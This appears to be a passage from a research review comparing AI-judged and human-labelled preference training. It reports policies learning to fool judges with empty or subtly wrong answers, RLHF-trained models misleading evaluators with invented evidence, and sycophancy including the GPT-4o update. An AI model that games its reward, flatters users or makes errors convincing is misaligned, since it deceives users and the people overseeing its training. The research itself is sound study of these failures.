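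Kenton and colleagues found that the policy exploited the judge sooner when they limited the judge to short verdicts without reasoning. They also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, expecting comparison to make it harder to fool, but the policy exploited this judge faster than one that read solutions singly. That test was preliminary and did not use DPO, but the result is a concern for online DPO, which depends on pairwise choices. The paper's main proposal, having a second copy of the policy criticise each solution before the judge votes, raised peak accuracy to 75% and largely prevented the decline.

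Only the answer key showed when accuracy had peaked. Essays and advice have no answer key, and the judge's scores don't show when training has passed the best checkpoint.

### Does a better judge help?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The study used eight frozen judges in 12 policy-judge pairings. In each pairing, the judge read the policy's solutions without seeing the correct answers and gave a probability that each solution was right. The table shows some results after 150 steps. A judge's AUC, measured before training, is the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

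| Judge | AUC | Policy | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Averaged over repeated runs, none of the 12 pairings raised accuracy by more than four points at any stage. Unlike in the curve of Gao and colleagues, accuracy did not clearly rise before it fell. To check whether the policies could have improved, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. On a larger set of 500 problems, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judges caused its earlier lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from chance. Its flat accuracy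 under the best judge may therefore reflect its own limits, but its collapse under the weakest judges does not, since its accuracy held steady when correct answers earned the reward.

A developer watching the training logs could have missed all this. With the 3B judge, the accuracy of the 1.5B policy's randomly sampled solutions rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but the accuracy of its most likely solutions hardly changed. Training had mostly concentrated the policy's output on answers that were already likely.

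Acceptance of wrong solutions eventually tended to rise less for judges that were better at telling right from wrong. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and this rise was −0.69, with a wide margin of error. Judge size was a poor predictor of the rise across model families. With the 0.5B policy, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters eventually accepted 37%, 67% and 85% of the wrong solutions they would once have rejected.

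Researchers disagree about whether a judge's absolute ability or its ability relative to the policy matters more. Kenton and colleagues emphasise the danger of a judge weaker than the policy. Wang found that one judge with a larger lead over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner than another with a smaller lead, which counts against the view that relative ability matters more. But Wang's 12 pairings of judge and policy are too few to separate the two explanations, and only one used a judge smaller than the policy. All the judges answered without reasoning, and the models were far smaller than those developers now deploy.

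Most of the wrong solutions in this experiment were ordinary ones with a mistake. In one that the 7B judge accepted, the policy worked correctly through a problem about drawings and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A rater who redid the sum would catch the error, but one in a hurry might not. Without human ratings of these solutions, we can't tell whether human labels would have prevented the drift or only slowed it.

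### Predicting which weakness training will find

Testing a judge before training can reveal answers it wrongly accepts, but not which of them a policy will learn to write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that a weakness must be both common and rewarded for a policy to learn it. Their measure, exposure, multiplies how often the starting policy writes a certain kind of answer by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With the 256 answers per step in their setup, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time earns less than one, so the policy should learn it later, if at all.

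The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost never wrote these unprompted (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers planted them in its earlier fine-tuning data at different rates. Across seven judges, the policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the kind of empty answer with the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the kind that the policy wrote most often came first in two.

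Predictions recorded in advance were also mostly correct. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one and a single factor predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six. In four more runs, they blocked one pattern and predicted which would replace it, and they were right in three.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to each problem and credits each one according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. The vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of answers on hard problems, so a fake answer they accepted received about 2.6 times as much credit as on easy ones. Concentrating training on difficult prompts, where there is most to learn, may therefore also reinforce exploitation of the judge's weaknesses more strongly.

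Exposure predicts which weakness the policy exploits first, but not which one it ends up exploiting. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other planted pattern later took over from the first, and in each case the judge accepted it more often. This agrees with the end-point formula, since these runs had no KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting point.

A judge's accuracy on normal answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge classified 97.9% of the policy's normal answers correctly but accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was built from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but accepted the bracket on only 13% of problems, and the policy exploited it once. Wang's judges that were better at telling good solutions from bad were harder to fool, but plausible solutions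 could still fool them. A judge that is good at spotting wrong steps may still accept an answer that contains no steps.

Lyu and colleagues studied one small policy and patterns they already knew about. In the control runs without planted patterns, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. Training a larger policy or training for longer might expose weaknesses that nobody thought to include in the audit.

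Researchers could in principle apply the method to human raters by measuring how often they accept each kind of bad answer the policy already writes. The original audit used 14 patterns on 471 problems. Repeating it with people would take about 6,600 labels, or $6,600 at a dollar each. The patterns would have to be different, because few people would accept a single bracket as the solution to an equation. Confident answers with a subtle error would be a better test, since policies can learn to persuade human raters of those too.

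## What human-labelled loops drift toward

People also rate some answers higher than they deserve, and a policy trained on their ratings can learn to write those answers. So if an AI-judged loop produces a different policy from a human-judged one, that policy is not necessarily worse.

### A loop with fresh human labels

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop that Anthropic ran, one of the few documented in which people kept labelling a policy's new answers. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. The researchers trained a reward model on these picks, trained a policy against it, and had the workers chat with the new policy to produce more comparisons. They updated the models roughly weekly for about five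 weeks and collected 22,000 new comparisons, or about 4,400 a week, which the AI-judged loop of Guo and colleagues would have used in 34 training steps.

Each round trained a new policy instead of continuing from the last one, so the loop did not re-anchor. The KL penalty was only 0.001, and Bai and colleagues think it made little difference. The length of training must therefore have been the main factor in how far the policy moved.

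To test whether the fresh labels helped, the researchers trained two policies on equal amounts of data. The first used about 44,000 comparisons of an early model's answers, and the second used an even mix of comparisons from the early model, an intermediate stage and the online loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. But their labels became harder to predict as the answers improved. The final reward model picked the workers' favourite in 74% of the early pairs, 70% of the intermediate pairs and 67% of the online pairs. The workers' ratings of the online policies also didn't match the reward model's predictions, so weekly relabelling did not eliminate the reward model's errors.

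Fresh labels also can't correct mistakes that raters keep making. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Crowdworkers also evaluated the policies, so a policy that invented more links could have looked like an improvement.

In an earlier version of the project, many policies drifted instead toward recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. To collect data on harmlessness, Bai and colleagues had asked workers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful answer. The labels therefore showed what to avoid but not what a good reply to a difficult request looks like. The workers had not asked for the recommendations, which resulted from the question they were given. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary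 requests.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the helpfulness data from Anthropic's project. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those features. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors.

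A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which multiplies the odds at the end point by 11 when $\beta = 0.1$. The labels also rewarded truthfulness, so the two preferences conflict mainly when the user is wrong.

Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, and counting all agreement as sycophancy exaggerates the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases in three collections of human preferences. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

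| User's claim | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena voters | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for more agreeable answers weak, partly because the two answers were often equally agreeable. Among pairs that differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Longer answers won at a rate similar to that 59% in some of the datasets Singhal and colleagues used, and answers grew considerably longer in training. But these figures do not control for other qualities of the answers.

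The last row varies most. Arena voters who had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim in their prompts strongly favoured the answer that agreed with them. Community Alignment's annotators, who were recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values, slightly favoured the answer that disagreed. Human-labelled loops could therefore drift in opposite directions depending on who the labellers are and what they are asked.

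Training against a reward model increases some kinds of sycophancy but not all. Sharma and colleagues studied the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which had learned from human labels on helpfulness and AI labels on harmlessness. During reinforcement learning, the policy increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text according to whether the user liked it, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat such mistakes.

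Much of the sycophancy may come from before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of their training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The study doesn't separate human from AI preferences or test repeated rounds. Still, it suggests that a loop often starts from a model that already agrees too much, and that labels would have to penalise agreement to undo this.

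### Confident answers

People also find it hard to notice errors in a confident answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers and another rated their overall quality. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

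Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without tone instructions, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. A policy trained on such judgments could lose reward for hedging even when hedging made it more accurate.

Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more assured, so this does not show that assertiveness caused the high ratings. Factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals did. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar ratings. They call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in other ways.

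Reward models can also learn to favour confidence over accuracy. One of Anthropic's tests paired an answer that admitted not knowing how US presidential elections work with a worse one that explained them in detail but gave the wrong number of electors. The reward model trained on Bai and colleagues' human labels strongly preferred the worse answer. But RLHF improved their larger policies' scores on another test of truthfulness, so training on human labels does not always have this effect.

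### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

A policy can go further and learn to write errors that people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* on two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

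All the policies trained on substitutes for live human verdicts. For the questions, one reward model had learned from Arena votes and another from people's careful judgments, made without a time limit. For the programs, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people.

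New evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged answers to the questions had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The ten engineering and computer science students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run them. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
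|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed human judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from how the model presented its errors. The trained question-answering policies invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently. The trained coding policy wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness does not explain their mistakes.

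When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the policies misled people far less often, so the flaw was in the reward. But the problem does not require human labels, because a rule based on two tests caused it just as reward models trained on human judgments did. If a judge checks only part of an answer, the policy can improve that part alone. The mathematics policy that got its judge to accept wrong solutions showed that AI judges have the same weakness.

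The time limits make the evaluators look less reliable than experts with much more time would be. But the limits are generous compared with much real labelling, and removing the limit from the training judgments did not prevent the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic at a time when 500 million people used it each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

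OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably added to the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

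Before release, the update did well on automated tests, but these did not measure sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April the sycophancy was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

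OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish results for each change alone, so the episode does not isolate the effect of human feedback. OpenAI also did not say whether people or AI models supplied the main signal. The episode does show how approval can fail as a safeguard. If users reward agreeable answers in training, similar users will tend to approve of the result in a trial.

### Raters who use AI

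Some labels that developers buy as human may come partly from AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era? (2026)* describes undisclosed AI use by crowdworkers as a growing concern for researchers. Researchers can disable copying and pasting, show the task as an image or tell workers not to use AI, but these measures only reduce the practice. The concern is mostly about written responses. It is unclear how often raters ask a chatbot which of two answers is better, though doing so takes little effort.

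If a quarter of the labels in the earlier example with answers A and B secretly came from the strongly biased judge, the policy would write A 73% of the time instead of 88%. Flipping a quarter of the human labels at random would have the same effect. Comparing this policy with an openly AI-judged one would understate the difference between human and AI preferences.

This is unlikely to explain the similar results in experiments that used Anthropic's early data, because Bai and colleagues published it before ChatGPT existed. It matters more for labels collected since then.

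Preventing raters from using AI does not guarantee good labels either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation (2026)* recruited 165 US crowdworkers to classify texts and disabled copying and pasting. The crowdworkers agreed with the study's other human annotators less often than language models did. Classifying texts differs from choosing a preferred answer, but a developer who checks raters against trusted labels might find that those who secretly use AI score better.

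### Which drifts AI judges share

In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose the more flattering answer more often than people did. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, so replacing one with an off-the-shelf judge could increase flattery. The test used 100 pairs and judges from 2025, and some of the flattery was crude. One answer called it "truly amazing" how well exercise matched good health. The Arena votes suggest that people who dislike crude flattery may still favour an answer that quietly accepts their side of an argument.

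The judges can recognise flattery, so their preference does not come from failing to notice it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions (2026)*, an AI rater's scores for flattery and agreement tracked human scores at least as closely as two people's scores tracked each other. A judge may still reward flattery it recognises when its instructions ask for something that resembles flattery.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote marking criteria for each value without any mention of sycophancy in its instructions. The criteria for social harmony nevertheless rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one small Llama policy with a judge that favoured the value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. They then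 measured how often each policy agreed with users when it should have challenged them:

| Training step | Average extra inappropriate agreement when the judge favoured the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

The gap was still growing when training stopped. By then, the policies averaged 39.9% inappropriate agreement when the judge favoured the value and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge. The researchers had chosen values likely to increase sycophancy, and values picked at random moved it in both directions. Instructions to human raters might have a similar effect, because people also associate such values with sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale (2026)*, chatbot answers that people rated as more empathetic also tended to be rated as more sycophantic.

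Sycophancy and growth in length can therefore arise with AI feedback as well as human feedback. Both kinds of rater probably also prefer confident answers, since reward models often penalise expressed uncertainty, though no experiment here gave people and current AI judges the same confident errors. Both also reward persuasive mistakes, but they are likely to miss different ones. A person with three minutes may skip a calculation that a model could redo in seconds, and a judge that only reads text cannot check whether a link is dead.

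The drift that looks most specific to people comes from users rating their own conversations. A user who asks whether they were right to cut off a friend has a stake in the answer, and may give a thumbs-up out of relief at hearing yes. Neither an AI judge nor a paid annotator reading the conversation later has that stake. This may be why Community Alignment's annotators did not share the Arena voters' preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, although the prompts and answers in the two collections also differed. If so, replacing users' votes with labels from outside raters could reduce this drift, whether those raters are people or AI models.

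## Loss of variety in the outputs

Preference training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. This happens even when people supply the labels, and much of the loss occurs before anyone compares two answers. An AI judge is therefore not the only possible cause, though a narrower model does seem likely when one judge's taste replaces those of hundreds of raters.

Variety can mean three things here. Variety within a prompt is how much a model's answers differ when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. Variety across prompts is how much its answers to different prompts differ, and it shrinks if every answer takes the same tone, for example. Variety across models is how much different companies' models differ on the same prompt. One kind can be lost while another remains. If two models each tell only one joke about coffee, neither has variety within that prompt, but there is still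 variety across the models if the jokes are different.

### Before and after training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the first two kinds. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 64,000 human comparisons, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They scored each set of 16 for variety within a prompt, and a pool of one summary per post for variety across prompts. To measure variety, they counted distinct word sequences, compared meanings using embeddings, and checked how often sentences contradicted or implied one another.

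RLHF made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and meaning. Variety between summaries of different posts fell less, and the contradiction measure hardly changed. Instruction-following models from AlpacaFarm showed no meaningful loss of variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. Strengthening the KL penalty further reduced variety among outputs for the same prompt, although the end-point formula predicts that it would keep the policy closer to its more varied starting model.

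A newer study followed the loss through each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family that publishes its intermediate checkpoints. The table shows the change in variety of meaning within prompts, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

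| Version | Imitating example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Imitation removed the most variety in both versions that included it. Think probably lost more than Instruct at this stage because it had learned from the written reasoning of only two other models. DPO removed more variety from Instruct than from Think. Instruct's preference data included pairs judged by GPT models, but Instruct also had more variety left to lose. The DPO datasets differed in other ways too, and neither version had a counterpart trained on human labels, so the result doesn't show what the AI judge contributed to the loss.

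Some of the loss of variety was desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In story writing, the trained models used more varied word sequences, but their stories became more similar in meaning. An AI judge still preferred those stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a win rate would not have revealed the loss. Narrowing is not universal, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match.

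### People prefer typical text

Human labels can narrow a model because people tend to like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the human reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The last term rewards answers that the starting model already finds likely. The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same rating for correctness. Raters found the more predictable answer more helpful, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model measured predictability. The two answers could still differ in clarity, so some of this preference may reflect real differences in quality.

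Training raises the starting model's probabilities to a power, as it does when the judge is a frozen copy of the policy that favours its own writing. Here the power is $1 + \alpha/\beta$, which is 6.7 when $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$. At that power, a model that starts out writing one of two equally good one-word answers 60% of the time ends up writing it 94% of the time.

The formula exaggerates the effect for longer answers, because the researchers fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token. If $\alpha$ is on the Bradley-Terry scale and one answer's tokens are typically 1.65 times as likely as another's, the bias adds 0.285 to the first answer's reward and multiplies its odds at the end point by 17. That is still enough to make less typical answers rare, even without an AI judge.

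This bias may be stronger or weaker in AI judges, since familiarity is one proposed cause of self-preference. No one appears to have estimated $\alpha$ for an AI judge on the same pairs. Having an AI judge label them would cost less than $70 at Lambert's prices.

The narrowing is most obvious when the answer is a single choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. But models may still be able to produce the other answers. *Verbalized Sampling* made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by prompting a model for five answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used can't fix the loss on its own, but they tested suppressing the model's written reasoning, not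 asking for several answers.

### When raters disagree

Many prompts have no answer that everyone prefers. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and the starting model writes both equally often. If each label comes from a different person, A wins 60% of comparisons, a reward gap of 0.41. A judge that sides with the majority 95% of the time turns the same split into a gap of 2.9. The share of A at the end point depends on the penalty as well:

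| Source of the labels | A's share at $\beta = 1$ | A's share at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| People split 51/49 | 51% | 60% |
| People split 60/40 | 60% | 98% |
| Judge siding with the majority 95% of the time | 95% | over 99.9% |

At $\beta = 1$, training on human labels preserves the split in opinion, while training on the judge's labels nearly erases it. At $\beta = 0.1$, training on human labels also nearly erases a 60/40 split, so using the judge makes a large difference only when opinion is more evenly divided. Re-anchoring eventually removes the minority answer in every row.

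*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that outputs can lose variety even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. It proposes replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety directly, so that the best policy gives each answer the share that the Bradley-Terry rewards imply. On Llama 2 7B, a version of this method brought the policy 29% closer to those shares, measured by KL divergence.

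Training on human labels often discards disagreement between raters before it can reach the policy. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair of answers, and found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most disagreements involved differences in taste or unclear prompts. Differences over how much detail to give, for example, played a part in about 40% of them.

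Developers usually reduce labels from several raters to a majority vote. If 60% of a population prefers response A to response B, the majority of five randomly chosen raters will pick A 68% of the time, which nearly doubles the reward gap between the two responses. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on every individual label. These models gave smaller gaps overall than those trained on majority votes, but both kinds of model were slightly worse than chance at using the gap to distinguish pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on. Models that predicted a range of possible ratings did better.

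The AI judge in the same study was no more sensitive to disagreement. In one dataset, it named a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. It also tended to favour the same kind of response. When people disagreed about two refusals, it favoured the one that recommended professional help 77% of the time and the other 12%. For unclear requests, it gave an average of 8.5 out of ten to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked what the user meant. A policy trained on these scores would ask fewer clarifying questions, although some users would rather be asked.

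Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human judgments for each item, enough to show how opinion splits. The scores from both reward models and AI judges correlated less with the average human rating when raters disagreed or when answers were similar in quality. Part of this drop would occur with any imperfect judge, because correlations shrink when answers differ less in quality. The result gives no reason to expect a reward model to handle divided opinion better than a live AI judge.

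A panel of different AI judges might preserve some of the disagreement among human raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that language models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people. But *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work in which models generally predicted human disagreement poorly. Soft labels, such as a 60/40 verdict, are similarly limited because they reflect the judge's own uncertainty, which may not match how people divide.

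Adding human raters won't help capture varied preferences if the answers they compare are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, found that people's preferences varied much more than models' answers, so the usual way of collecting comparisons failed to capture the range of preferences. Changing how the candidate answers were sampled helped standard training methods learn those preferences better. The problem can grow in online training, because raters can't choose an answer that the policy no longer produces.

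### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare the variety of outputs after training on human labels with that after training on AI labels, with everything else equal. Theory suggests that the AI-trained policy would produce less varied outputs at the same $\beta$, since AlpacaFarm's single-prompt GPT-4 labels varied far less than human labels. The size of the difference is unknown, because training on human labels can also remove most minority answers.

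The experiment would need little new training, because Lee and colleagues already had two summarisers that differed mainly in the labels used to train them. Someone could sample 16 summaries per post from each. Comparing the policies at equal distance from the starting model, as well as at equal $\beta$, would help because a more consistent judge acts like a smaller $\beta$.

### Similarity between companies' models

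Different companies' models often give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers per question from each model and reported detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question exceeded 0.8, on an embedding scale where 1 means identical. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, averaged 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

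These figures make the convergence look more extreme than it is, because answers to the same question are much more similar than answers to unrelated ones, even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated questions, but typically 0.70 to 0.72 for answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of the original study's same-prompt pairs. Some real convergence therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

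The best-known example also needs correcting. Jiang and colleagues reported that models' metaphors about time fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. In a larger set of the original answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90% and weaving in only 3%, along with many other rare images. That is still very little variety, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett that found models' answers to standard creativity tests substantially more alike than people's.

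A shared judge could make models more similar. Suppose two companies' models choose between answers A and B, and one writes A 60% of the time while the other writes it 20% of the time. Both train with the same judge, which gives A a reward 0.3 higher than B. At $\beta = 0.1$, the shares of A rise to 97% and 83%, and after a second round anchored to the updated models, both are at least 99%. If the second company's judge had preferred B by the same amount, its model's share of A would have fallen to 1% in the first round.

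Human raters with the same average taste would make different companies' models more alike, just as a shared AI judge would. The shared judge adds to this effect only where separate groups of raters would have differed, or where it favours one output and people have no preference. For example, if several phrasings are equally good, chance errors in human labels might favour different phrasings at different companies, but a shared judge would favour the same one everywhere.

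This follows from the formula, but nobody appears to have tested it by training different companies' models with shared and separate judges. The observed similarity could have other causes. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and training on other models' output, though they say the exact causes remain unclear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies, especially the more accurate ones, often make the same mistakes, but shared training data could also explain this.

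*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It lists preference training as one possible reason but did not test that explanation. The correlations overstate how similar the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

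Models may lose more variety from copying the same teacher's answers than from sharing a judge. In Olmo 3, imitation removed more variety than DPO did, and in the preference-leakage experiments, students that copied a teacher's answers showed much more leakage than a student trained only on the teacher's choices between answers. Developers of open models often train on both answers written by GPT-4 and preference datasets it labelled, such as UltraFeedback, so similarity between their models isn't enough to tell which practice caused it.

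## Correcting an AI-judged loop with written principles and human labels

According to the end-point formula, a judge's bias $b$ toward an answer multiplies that answer's probability by $e^{b/\beta}$, up to rescaling. Raising $\beta$ weakens this effect but also limits the changes people want. The alternative is to reduce the bias itself, by changing the judge's instructions or using human labels to correct its verdicts.

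### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human preference labels with AI labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied all the labels for helpfulness. The researchers wrote two sets of 16 short principles about harm, one for each of two training stages.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful content, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The model then criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. The researchers repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and on ordinary helpful ones. This stage changes the starting policy, so harmless answers are already common when the judging begins.

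The second stage changes the reward:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. A separate language model reads both answers and a randomly chosen principle from the second set, then picks the better answer.
3. The probabilities it gives the two options become a soft label.
4. A reward model learns from the 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.
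5. The policy trains against that reward model.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it lost little helpfulness. But this comparison didn't isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones. The researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer, between two equally harmless answers, one that explained its objections over one that dodged the question. The human harmlessness labels came from Anthropic's earlier project, which gave no such instruction. Those labels probably rewarded dodging, which may be why the policy trained on them scored worse.

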